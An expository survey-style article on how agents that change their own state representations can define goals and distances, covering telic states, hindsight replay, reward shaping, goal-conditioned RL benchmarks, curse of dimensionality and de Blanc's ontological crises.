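Memory bits and utilities both keep the state space and add something to it. *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023) proposed that the agent instead begin with a goal and derive its states from it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* traces this idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that nothing makes all cups fundamentally alike, and that we group them because we use them all for drinking. Similarly, someone crossing a busy road needs to know about the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on that road needs to know which taxis are free.

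*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) expresses this idea mathematically. An experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Since chance affects what happens, a policy produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a preference between such distributions, and a telic state (from the Greek *telos*, "end") is a class of distributions that are equally good under that preference. Despite its name, a telic state classifies whole courses of events rather than describing a single moment.

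Suppose you can walk to the park by six routes. If you only want to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass your favourite café form one telic state and the rest form another.

This definition has no trouble with goals about histories, because it classifies histories. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* predicts that agents built this way would learn long sequences with rare rewards faster than ordinary reward-driven agents, but it reports no experiment testing this. The need for memory also seems to remain, because a policy in this framework chooses each action based on the whole past experience. The agent still has to remember whether it has been to the café. It can compress that memory by keeping only what the goal makes relevant, but the designer of a reward machine can do the same.

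There is a technical problem too. Real agents can't detect tiny differences in probability, so Amir and colleagues treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a threshold ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and three policies succeed 50, 58 and 66 per cent of the time. The first is equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first and third differ by 16 points, so they aren't equivalent. Because the relation doesn't divide the policies into separate classes, the agent also needs fixed boundaries between classes.

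### A distance between distributions

Telic states come with a distance, but it runs from a policy to a class of distributions. For a policy π that produces the distribution P_π, the telic distance to a class S is

R = min { D_KL(P ‖ P_π) : P in S }

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to P_π's. It measures how badly P_π predicts experiences that came from P. The formula is structured like the distance from a point to a region, with distributions in place of positions.

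Suppose the robot's program gets it to the bay in half its runs, and the class S contains all distributions with a success rate of at least 90 per cent. The telic distance is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

The larger this distance is, the more quickly lucky streaks become rare as the number of runs grows. The present program has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in at least 9 of 10 runs, and about a 0.02 per cent chance of succeeding in at least 18 of 20. If the robot improves its program until it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the distance falls to about 0.05 bits.

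The telic distance therefore measures progress in learning, which makes it attractive for an agent that rewrites its program. It doesn't measure progress within a run, since the program stays 0.53 bits from S while the robot drives from (4, 9) to (7, 9).

The measure is also not a metric, or even a quasimetric. The distance from 50 to 80 per cent is 0.28 bits and from 80 to 90 per cent is 0.05, but the direct distance from 50 to 90 per cent is 0.53, which breaks the triangle inequality. More seriously, if a program never reaches the bay, its distance from S is infinite. The distance stays infinite even after a rewrite gets the robot halfway there for the first time, so the measure gives no guidance when the agent needs it most.

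### Telic-controllability

A goal can divide experiences into classes that the agent cannot realistically reach. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* gives the example of a chess player in the opening. Checkmate is too far off to plan for, but the player can act on the goals of developing the pieces and controlling the centre.

Amir and colleagues call a set of telic states telic-controllable if the agent can reach every one of them from its default policy through a finite number of policy changes, each with a divergence of at most δ. Coarser telic states give the agent less to keep track of, but moving between them may require larger policy changes. If a telic state is too far away, their algorithm creates an intermediate one and ranks it between the agent's present state and the distant one. Strictly speaking, this gives the agent a new goal, because it adds preferences that the old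 goal lacked.

They demonstrate this with an agent that starts at 0 on a line and takes 30 random steps. It wants to finish between 1 and 3 and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1. Its policy consists of the mean and standard deviation of each step, initially 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, there are three telic states:

- The agent is more likely to finish in the good region than in the bad one, by at least 0.1.
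- It is more likely to finish in the bad region, by at least 0.1.
- The two probabilities differ by less than 0.1.

The agent can change its policy by at most 1 bit per time step. Amir and colleagues report that all three classes are within reach at first, but that the good region's class is too far away once they move the region's centre from 2 to 2.5. The algorithm then adds an intermediate class, the agent adopts a policy with mean 1.37 and standard deviation 1.15, and the good region is within reach again.

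These numbers are inconsistent. By the paper's formula, 30 steps with a mean of 1.37 take the agent to about 41 on average, far beyond the good region. Moving the region also shouldn't have put it out of reach, because steps with a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would land the agent in the moved region about 28 per cent of the time and in the bad region about 8 per cent. The 20-point difference is twice the threshold, and the change of policy requires only 0.46 bits per step. The demonstration illustrates the algorithm well enough, but it isn't evidence that small shifts in a goal create the problem the algorithm solves.

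### When the goal changes

If states are derived from goals, an agent that changes its goal also changes its state space. Suppose one program drives the robot straight to the bay, another goes through the pick-up area first, and both reach the bay in 90 per cent of runs. They belong to the same telic state if the goal is to reach the bay. If the goal changes to delivering a parcel, the second program still succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, but the first never does. A distance fixed in advance between the old telic states can't reflect this difference, because those states were defined without regard to the parcel.

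This is a good argument against giving an agent one permanent distance over goal-specific states. It is a weaker argument against all fixed structure, because the framework's possible observations and actions, and its formula for the divergence, stay the same when the goal changes. The agent can regroup its experiences and calculate a new distance, provided it still has the details its previous goal allowed it to ignore. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* predicts that brains similarly keep two different hand movements towards the same button distinct at the sensorimotor level, even if they treat them as equivalent at a more conceptual level.

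Steunebrink and colleagues separate the world model from goals, which has a similar effect. The robot can ignore the parcel while planning a trip to the bay and still keep the parcel in its model.

A self-modifying agent can alter this lower layer too. If the robot adds a battery sensor, its new experiences contain readings that its old ones lack. The divergence between the old and new distributions then has no definite value until the robot chooses how to compare them, for example by leaving out the battery readings.

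## Does a distance help an agent reach its goals? The experiments

Most experiments on goals and distances avoid this difficulty by fixing the agent's sensors, and with them its state space, in advance. They can still test whether an agent reaches its goals more often with a distance to guide it. The results depend heavily on where the distance comes from. Distances written by hand have sometimes done badly, while distances that agents learned from experience have done very well on some tasks and failed almost completely on others.

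### Learning from a yes-or-no test

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm using only a test of whether it had met its goal. The arm got a reward of −1 after every step that left the goal unmet, and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm almost never succeeds, so nearly every action gets −1 and the arm learns very little.

Their solution was to reuse failures. Suppose the floor robot sets out for the loading bay and ends up at (6, 3). The trip failed, but it would have succeeded if the goal had been (6, 3), so the robot stores the trip a second time with (6, 3) as the goal. After many such trips it has learned to reach many places, which helps it find the bay.

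"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tests its method on strings of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting string into a random target. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm solved the task only for strings of up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, it solved the task for strings of up to 50 bits, although there are about 10¹⁵ possible 50-bit strings.

A distance solves this puzzle too. The number of wrong bits equals the number of actions left, so a reward of minus that number guides the agent straight to the target. Counting differences works here because the agent, unlike the coffee robot, can correct any difference at any time.

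The arm had three harder tasks: pushing a box to a target on a table, lifting a box to a target in the air, and hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach. The arm succeeded if the box ended within 7 centimetres of its target, or the puck within 20 centimetres. The standard algorithm solved none of these tasks, but with hindsight replay it solved all three almost perfectly. The goal test uses a distance, but the arm's reward was the same whether the object ended 1 centimetre outside that range or 30.

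### Rewards for getting closer

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried replacing the yes-or-no reward with one that depends on distance:

r = λ|g − b|ᵖ − |g − b′|ᵖ

Here g is the target, b and b′ are the object's positions before and after the action, and λ and p are settings. With λ = 0, the arm is penalized for the object's remaining distance from the target. With λ = 1, its reward is the amount by which the action reduced the distance.

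No agent trained with these rewards solved any of the tasks, with or without hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances didn't help, nor did capping large ones or adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. Both are easiest to see with the squared distance, the best of the rewards they tried. One is that the reward doesn't match the test for success. If distances are in metres, moving the box from 30 to 20 centimetres away from the target raises the reward at each later step by 0.05. Moving it from 8 to 6 centimetres away raises the reward by only 0.0028, even though this move turns a failure into a success.

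The other reason is that the reward discourages experimenting. If a clumsy push sends the box from 20 to 30 centimetres away, the arm's reward is 0.05 lower at every step from then on, so it does better by leaving the box alone, which it learned to do in some runs. Under the yes-or-no reward, the same push doesn't lower the reward, because the arm gets −1 at either distance.

This is good evidence against using straight-line distance as the whole reward, but weaker evidence against distances in general. The guarantee for potential shaping applies when a designer adds a distance term to the original reward, but here the distance replaced that reward.

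The arm that succeeded was also learning a kind of distance. With a reward of −1 for each failed step and a discount factor of 0.98, a state 10 failed steps from success has a value of about −9.1, and a state 50 failed steps away has a value of about −31.8. The arm's value estimates therefore tend to rank states by the time left. The experiment compares a distance that people supplied with one that the agent learned.

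### Riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place at the same time. It rode in circles because it was rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalised for moving away. If the goal is far away and the circle has a radius of 30 metres, each lap takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer to the goal and then the same distance back, so every lap adds to the total reward.

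Klassen reduces this to a line of positions, where each move costs 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one move back together earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than it would by arriving. Potential shaping subtracts 3 for the return move, so the same loop loses 2, which shows that the problem came from the reward and not from the distance.

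Engineers still use distances this way. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a reward term for the change in distance to the goal at each step, so that moving away cancels the reward for moving closer (the published formula has the sign reversed, so it would reward moving away). The reward also has many other terms, including penalties for leaning sideways and for going faster than 2.5 metres per second. Such terms can conflict. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) rewards a bicycle for staying close to a path and penalizes it for leaning, although a bicycle has to lean to follow a curve.

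A reward that breaks the shaping condition doesn't always make the agent go in circles. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler rewards that lack the condition's guarantee. Their designers have to test whether the robot will exploit the reward.

### Learned distances on OGBench

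*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 85 datasets for testing agents that learn only from recordings of earlier behaviour. The agent then has to reach new goals in mazes, object-moving tasks, puzzles and drawing tasks, and is scored by its success rate over five pairs of starting states and goals.

Of the six methods they tested, only behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, learns no distance. The other five estimate the value of each state for a given goal, and in a predictable world that value encodes a distance. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving and γ is the discount factor, then V = γᵈ, where d is the number of steps left. Jeon and Lee (2026) point out in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* that the agent can recover d by taking the logarithm of V to base γ. Wang and colleagues' quasimetric method, QRL, differs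 from the other four because its network can't break the triangle inequality.

The table gives success rates for some of the tasks.

| Task | Imitation | QRL | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, large maze, long recordings | 29% | 86% | 58% |
| Point robot, large maze, short recordings | 7% | 84% | 31% |
| Point robot, maze with random teleporters, long recordings | 25% | 4% | 45% |
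| Four-legged robot, giant maze, long recordings | 0% | 14% | 65% |
| Robot arm, moving one cube | 6% | 5% | 68% |
| Robot arm, nine-button puzzle | 2% | 1% | 95% |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze, long recordings, camera images | 11% | 0% | 94% |

QRL clearly does best in ordinary mazes with a simple robot, and its lead is larger when the recordings are short. The long recordings last 1,000 steps and the short ones 200, according to *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025). With the short recordings, QRL drops only from 86 to 84 per cent, while HIQL, which picks intermediate targets and then actions to reach them, drops from 58 to 13. A long journey rarely fits inside a short recording, so the agent has to join several recordings together, and the triangle inequality helps it do this.

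Imitation beats QRL in the maze where portals send the robot to random places. Park and colleagues warn that QRL is too optimistic in unpredictable worlds like this one.

QRL also does no better than imitation on the cube and puzzle tasks. The best scores on both come from GCIQL, a value method whose network doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality. The benchmark therefore supports learning an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, but it supports requiring that estimate to be a quasimetric only in some of the mazes.

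### The results of 2026

More recent methods have overcome many of QRL's weaknesses in mazes. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* tests ReQRL, which estimates what the agent's controls can do and where the obstacles are. It compares ReQRL with QRL, Giammarino and Qureshi's EikHiQRL, and two strong rivals that don't enforce a quasimetric. Of these two, OTA estimates values over longer stretches of time, and GAS uses a graph to join pieces of recordings.

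| Task | QRL | EikHiQRL | ReQRL | OTA | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, giant maze, long recordings | 73% | 71% | 91% | 83% | 86% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, long recordings | 0% | 56% | 77% | 35% | 47% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, exploratory recordings | 0% | 9% | 83% | 79% | 92% |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze, long recordings | 1% | 80% | 86% | 95% | 86% |

Quasimetric methods now do about as well in mazes as the best of the other methods. ReQRL has its clearest advantage with a simulated car, which can't drive directly sideways. In the giant maze with long recordings, the car reached its goal 60 per cent of the time with ReQRL and 40 per cent with GAS. ReQRL also keeps robots away from walls. In the giant maze, the humanoid touched a wall in 7 per cent of time steps with ReQRL and 25 per cent with QRL.

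ReQRL's distance is only part of the reason for its success. The researchers also chose which coordinates to measure distance over, and a separate program drives the robot from one waypoint to the next. With the four-legged robot, ReQRL scored 77 per cent, EikHiQRL 56 and QRL 0. EikHiQRL shares much of ReQRL's design, so comparing ReQRL with EikHiQRL is a fairer guide to what a better distance adds than comparing it with QRL.

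Scores for the same method also vary between studies. In the giant maze with the point robot and long recordings, HIQL succeeded 46 per cent of the time in Park and colleagues' tests and 6 per cent in the ReQRL comparison. A small difference between scores from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Jeon and Lee tested longer tasks, including a puzzle with 24 buttons and an arm that has to arrange eight cubes. Over five tasks, imitation averaged 0 per cent, QRL 1 per cent, and their own method, DCRL, 64 per cent. QRL and DCRL both learn distances, so their results depend on how they learn them.

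DCRL learns the distance between two states in a recording by splitting the stretch between them at the midpoint and adding the lengths of the two halves. It learns those lengths first, by splitting each half in the same way. A stretch of 64 steps needs only 6 rounds of splitting, while a method that works back one step at a time may need a chain of 63 estimates, in which errors build up. DCRL then combines pieces of different recordings to find shorter routes.

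The order in which DCRL learned mattered greatly in the giant humanoid maze, where its success rate fell from 93 to 18 per cent when it learned long stretches before short ones. In a separate test on ten simpler environments, removing the search for shorter routes lowered success from 68 to 45 per cent.

SHARSA, a hierarchical method, averaged 55 per cent over the five long tasks and did better than DCRL on both cube tasks, by 74 to 37 per cent with four cubes and by 15 to 5 per cent with eight. Jeon and Lee note that these tasks take fewer steps than the humanoid maze, so length alone doesn't explain why they are hard. Like QRL, DCRL assumes that actions have predictable results.

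### Raw distances and learned ones

The puzzle shows why comparing raw states can mislead an agent. Pressing a button changes its colour and the colours of the buttons next to it. On a three-by-three grid, if the middle button and the four beside it are wrong, one press of the middle button corrects all five. But if only the middle button is wrong, the agent has to press all five. The second position is closer to the goal if distance is the number of wrong buttons, although it needs five times as many presses.

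Comparing images pixel by pixel can be worse. Suppose a camera above the floor shows the robot as a dark square on a pale background. Once the robot no longer overlaps its target position, the picture differs from the target picture by the same number of pixels whether the robot is 1 metre away or 8. If somebody dims the lights, every pixel changes even though the robot hasn't moved.

A learned embedding is meant to fix this by turning each state or image into a list of numbers that the agent can compare instead. In contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), the agent scores how well recorded states match possible goals. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* describes the training as raising the score of a goal that came later in the same recording and lowering the scores of other goals. Two images that look different can therefore match well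 if one soon leads to the other.

With camera images of the four-legged robot in the large maze, CRL succeeded 84 per cent of the time after training on long recordings but only 11 per cent after short ones. CRL's embedding reflects what happened in the recordings, which may not include the best route. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) presents Temporal Metric Distillation, which also starts with contrastive learning but then reduces its distances towards the shortest possible ones.

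Describing the goal differently can also help. In *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks*, Akakzia and Sigaud (2022) trained a robot arm to arrange five objects. Some agents were given a target position for each object, while others were given a set of yes-or-no relations, such as whether one object was close to or above another. Thirty such relations allow about a billion combinations, of which about 75,000 are physically possible.

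Both kinds of agent learned from success alone, but the agents given target positions, unlike the agents given relations between objects, also needed a curriculum that took account of their progress. The comparison isn't quite fair, because putting an object at an exact position is harder than putting it above another object, wherever that is. Still, it suggests that a larger and more meaningful goal region can make learning easier without a measure of distance between states.

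### Progress in skill

The curriculum in that experiment used learning progress, which is how much better an agent is getting at reaching a goal, not how close it is to the goal. If the floor robot's success rate from (4, 9) rises from 20 to 60 per cent, it has made a lot of learning progress, even though it still starts each attempt 4 metres from the bay.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built a language-model agent that predicts its own learning progress and uses the predictions to decide what to practise. For each goal g, it calculates

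ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|

where C_now is its predicted chance of success and C_before is the prediction of an earlier version of the predictor, which it has saved. The agent trains the predictor on the results of its recent attempts. It mostly picks goals in proportion to ALP, but picks some at random in order to explore.

The experiments took place in Little-Zoo, a text-based world with about 20 million goals. Each goal combines an instruction, such as growing a plant or a lion, with a set of available objects. The agent trained on 25,000 of these goals. Eighty per cent of them were impossible, for instance because there was no water to grow the plants that an animal needs, so an agent that practised goals at random would waste most of its time. Only about 25 (0.1 per cent) involved growing carnivores.

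Of the methods that didn't need experts to sort the goals into groups, only MAGELLAN reached a 90 per cent success rate in every category over 500,000 attempts. Picking goals at random and tracking progress separately for each goal both fell short. A method that used expert groups learned faster because it could set aside the impossible goals all at once.

MAGELLAN's advantage is that it can apply what it learns about one goal to similar ones. As it trains, its language model moves related goals closer together in an embedding. It therefore learns a kind of nearness between goals, which it uses to predict skill. On goals it hadn't practised, its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for the method with expert groups.

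Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent was already making progress on growing carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its predictions over to the new goals and did about as well as the method with expert groups. When progress had stalled on every goal, MAGELLAN's predictions didn't help, and the agent found new areas of progress sooner with the expert groups.

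This measure would suit an agent that rewrites its own program, because it compares the agent's present abilities with its past ones and doesn't require a distance between states. But ALP ignores the direction of change, so that the agent will return to goals it is forgetting. A rewrite that cut the success rate from 60 to 20 per cent would therefore score 0.4, the same as one that raised it from 20 to 60. The agent would have to keep the sign to know whether the rewrite had helped. It would also need the success rate itself to distinguish goals it has mastered from goals it can never reach, since both score zero.

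The evidence is also narrow. The language model had only 248 million parameters, and Little-Zoo is fully predictable. Gaven and colleagues advise against applying their results to open-ended learning in the real world.

### The same state space throughout

MAGELLAN's agent got new goals during training, but it kept the same eight actions and the same kind of text description. In OGBench, each goal is a complete state in a space the researchers fixed beforehand. No agent in these experiments added a variable to its own state description or had to decide what an old distance meant in a new space.

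The closest thing to such a test is to compare a method's scores when researchers give it different descriptions of the world. In Park and colleagues' tests with the four-legged robot, the medium maze and long recordings, QRL had a success rate of 88 per cent using the robot's state and 0 per cent using camera images. CRL's rate fell only from 95 to 94 per cent. With one cube, QRL did better with images, scoring 41 per cent compared with 5 per cent using state information.

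These figures show that a method for learning distances can work well in one representation and fail in another. An agent that redesigns its own state space may therefore have to replace both its distances and its method for learning them. Each agent learned from scratch, so the figures don't show whether a distance remains useful after the representation changes.

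## What happens to a goal and its distance when the representation changes

An agent that changes its own state space has to convert its goal region and distance function to the new states. How hard this is depends on the kind of change. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that converting goals is a range of problems of different difficulty, which researchers had treated as a single problem. In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and states in an agent's model. One broad category in the thesis is changes in granularity, or level of detail.

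### Adding a dimension

The easiest change is one where the agent knows exactly which old state each new state corresponds to. Suppose the floor robot adds its battery charge c, in per cent, to its state. It can recover the old state by dropping c:

φ(x, y, c) = (x, y)

The new goal region is the preimage of the old one, meaning all the new states that φ sends into G. For the loading bay, this is every (x, y, c) with x and y between 8 and 10 and any charge at all. The old distance carries over in the same way:

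d′(a, b) = d(φ(a), φ(b))

This new distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality because d does. But it is only a pseudometric, because (4, 9, 20) and (4, 9, 90) are at distance zero from each other. The robot at (4, 9) is still 4 metres from the bay, whatever its charge.

The distance to the region stays the same only if every old goal state still has a new state that maps to it. Suppose the new model also includes a pillar that fills the near half of the bay, up to x = 9. No new state maps to those positions, so the nearest goal state is now 5 metres away. The robot should therefore recalculate the distance to the preimage instead of reusing the old distance.

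Under the lifted distance, the robot has no reason to charge its battery. If it had only enough charge to drive 2 metres, it would still measure its distance to the goal as 4 metres, and driving back to the charger would count as moving away from the goal.

A lifted cost-to-go can still be useful to a robot that plans ahead. If the new model only adds restrictions, such as obstacles or a limited battery, every route in the new model was also a route in the old one, at no greater cost. The old cost-to-go never exceeds the new one, so it is an admissible estimate, and A\* will still find the best route. This guarantee fails if the new model adds abilities. For example, once the robot can climb the wall, its old figure of 15.7 metres is too high.

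### Merging states

An agent can also make its representation coarser to save memory or planning time. Suppose the robot divides the floor into cells 3 metres wide, starting from 0. Since the floor ends at 10 metres, the last row and column are only 1 metre wide.

The bay covers 4 square metres, but no set of cells matches it exactly, so the robot can only bracket its goal between two regions. The inner region is the corner cell, with both coordinates from 9 to 10, which covers 1 square metre and is the only cell entirely inside the bay. The outer region is the four cells that overlap the bay, which together cover the square from 6 to 10, or 16 square metres. The robot has certainly succeeded if it is in the corner cell and certainly failed if it is outside all four cells. The other three cells cover 15 square metres, of which 3 are in the bay, so a robot that is equally likely to be anywhere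 in them has a one in five chance of success.

Distances also become ranges. The robot at (4, 9) is in a cell that runs from 3 to 6 along the x-axis, where positions are between 2 and 5 metres from the bay. If it drives to (5, 9), it stays in the same cell, so it can't detect any progress.

Smaller cells make the bracket tighter, but the position of their edges also matters. With cells 2 metres wide, the bay is exactly one cell. In general, merging states preserves a goal region if the agent never merges a state inside the region with one outside it. An agent that designs its own cells can check this before merging any states.

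Dropping a dimension merges all the states that differ only in that dimension, so it needs the same check. If the robot stopped tracking x, it couldn't distinguish (9, 9), which is in the bay, from (4, 9), which is not. A system that deletes the dimensions that have been irrelevant the longest, as in Semantically Closed Learning, could delete one that a rarely used goal depends on.

### Metres and battery charge

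Now suppose the robot must have at least 50 per cent charge when it is in the bay. It drives from (4, 9) to (8, 9), and its charge falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Its Euclidean (straight-line) distance to the goal region combines its shortfall in position with its shortfall in charge:

| How the robot records charge | Distance before the drive | Distance after the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Per cent, from 0 to 100 | √(4² + 30²) ≈ 30.3 | √(0² + 40²) = 40 |
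| Fraction, from 0 to 1 | √(4² + 0.3²) ≈ 4.01 | √(0² + 0.4²) = 0.4 |

The robot has moved away from its goal according to the first measure but has almost reached it according to the second. A self-modifying agent that rescaled one variable could therefore reverse its judgement of whether an action had helped.

The scale matters because it determines how many metres one percentage point of charge counts as. If a point counts as w metres, the drive brings the robot closer to its goal when (40w)² is less than 4² + (30w)², which holds when w is below about 0.15. Above that value, the drive takes the robot farther from its goal.

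Declaring units prevents accidental changes to this rate. If the robot counts one percentage point of charge as 10 centimetres, then after a switch to fractions it counts a full charge as 10 metres, so the drive reduces the distance from 5 to 4 in both encodings. But neither units nor the strict data types of Semantically Closed Learning can determine which rate is right. At 20 centimetres per point, the same drive would increase the distance from about 7.2 to 8.

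The robot could get a rate automatically by dividing each dimension by its past spread, as the Mahalanobis distance does. Suppose its position has had a standard deviation of 1 metre. If its charge has had a standard deviation of 20 points, a point of charge counts as much as 5 centimetres, and the drive is progress. If the robot has always stayed near full charge, with a standard deviation of 3 points, a point counts as much as 33 centimetres, and the drive is a setback.

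No fixed rate can be right in every case, because the answer depends on where the charger is. Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second and uses 2.5 points of charge per metre, and the charger adds one point per second. If the charger is in the bay at (8, 9), the robot is 44 seconds from success at the start and 40 seconds after the drive. If the charger is at (0, 9), behind the robot, the best plan takes 72 seconds: 4 to reach the charger, 60 to charge from 10 to 70 per cent, and 8 to drive to the bay. A robot that drives to the bay first will be stranded there, because the charger is 8 metres away and the robot has only enough charge to drive 4. Cost-to-go gives the correct answer in both cases, but the robot can't calculate it until it has learned how charging works.

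### Too many dimensions

An agent that keeps adding dimensions has another problem, even if they all use the same scale. Take two random points in a cube with n dimensions and sides of length 1. The squared difference between them in each coordinate has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180, so the sum over n coordinates has a mean of n/6 and a variance of 7n/180. For large n, the distance itself therefore has

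mean ≈ √(n/6)

standard deviation ≈ √(7n/180) / (2√(n/6)) ≈ 0.24

In 6 dimensions, the distance between two points is typically about 1, give or take 0.24. In 600 dimensions, it is about 10, still give or take 0.24, so nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart.

*When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) proved a more general result. If the variance of the distances from a point, each divided by their average, shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, the farthest data point ends up barely farther away than the nearest. The dimensions don't have to be independent or follow the same distribution. In the paper's simulations with a million random points, the farthest point was about 10 million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only 4 times as far in 20 dimensions.

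Changing the distance formula helps somewhat. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, compared Euclidean distance with Manhattan distance, which adds up the coordinate differences. For both, the gap between the farthest and nearest points, divided by the nearest distance, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions, n, grows. But this relative gap is usually larger with Manhattan distance. With ten random points in 20 dimensions, it was larger in 97 per cent of trials.

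Aggarwal and colleagues got still more contrast by raising the coordinate differences to a power below 1, but the resulting formula breaks the triangle inequality. With a power of 1/2, for example, the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is (1 + 1)² = 4, while the route through (1, 0) has length 1 + 1 = 2. A progress measure also needs more than contrast, since a distance can separate states clearly and still put them in the wrong order.

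Extra dimensions may do less harm when they vary together. Beyer and colleagues also tested points that all lay on a plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, and the distances behaved much as they would in one or two dimensions. If a robot starts recording its battery's voltage, charge and remaining range, and the three rise and fall together, the effect is close to adding one dimension.

A goal region can also leave irrelevant dimensions unconstrained. Suppose the robot adds 600 dimensions for the brightness of patches in its camera image, each varying at random between 0 and 1. If its goal is a single complete state, with position (8, 9) and a particular brightness in every patch, the patches alone keep it about 10 units from the goal. The last metre of the drive reduces the distance only from about 10.05 to 10, while random changes in brightness typically shift it by about 0.2. If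 the goal is a region that allows any brightness, the last metre reduces the distance from 1 to 0. An agent that adds many dimensions therefore has a good reason to define its goals as regions instead of complete states.

### When the agent has no exact map

All these conversions rely on a known map between old and new states. An agent that replaces its model with a better one may not have such a map, and the new model may not contain the things its goal refers to. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows how to judge whether it has succeeded.

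de Blanc proposed working out φ from the structure of the two models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action u, a matrix Tᵘ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has subscript 0 and the new one has subscript 1. The map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map, φ⁻¹, goes the other way, although it need not be an exact inverse.

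The agent looks for the pair of maps that lets each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, for example, it can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. This should agree with the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. The agent therefore minimizes

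Σ over actions u of [ D(T₁ᵘ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵘφ) + D(T₀ᵘ ‖ φT₁ᵘφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the states. (In de Blanc's printed formula, the last two terms multiply matrices whose sizes don't match, so the version here follows his description in words.) If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state is the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it.

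de Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. His program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and the best of 10 runs matched the cells as in the second column below. The other columns apply this map to the original goal, to a different goal, and to the number of steps to the right end.

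| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 | Translated steps to the right end | True steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original goal translates perfectly because the agent can recognise the right end of the corridor by sight. Translating a goal in the middle of the corridor would turn a yes-or-no goal region into a graded one. For example, if the goal were to stand in old cell 3, new cell 3 would count as half a success.

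The translated distance puts all five cells in the right order, so the agent could use it to check that it was getting closer. But the distance from the left end is one step too short. An agent with enough energy for only three steps would set out for the right end and stop just before it.

de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large models. It also needs a finite number of states, so the floor robot would have to divide its floor into cells first. The most serious limit for a self-modifying agent is that both models must have the same sensors and the same actions. A robot that adds a battery sensor doesn't meet this condition, and de Blanc leaves such cases for others to solve.

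### Goals that survive a new model

*Ontology identification*, an undated wiki page on the forum LessWrong, discusses the same difficulty using the example of an agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible. In the agent's first model, carbon atoms are basic objects, and diamond consists of carbon atoms each bound to four others. The agent then learns that atoms have nuclei. The sensible response would be to redefine a carbon atom as an atom with six protons in its nucleus. The page calls this utility rebinding and states that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for it, which overlooks de Blanc's formula.

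Preventing the agent from changing its model wouldn't solve the problem. If it could consider only universes made of basic atoms, it would have to explain quantum experiments as simulations run on an enormous computer made of such atoms. It would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer.

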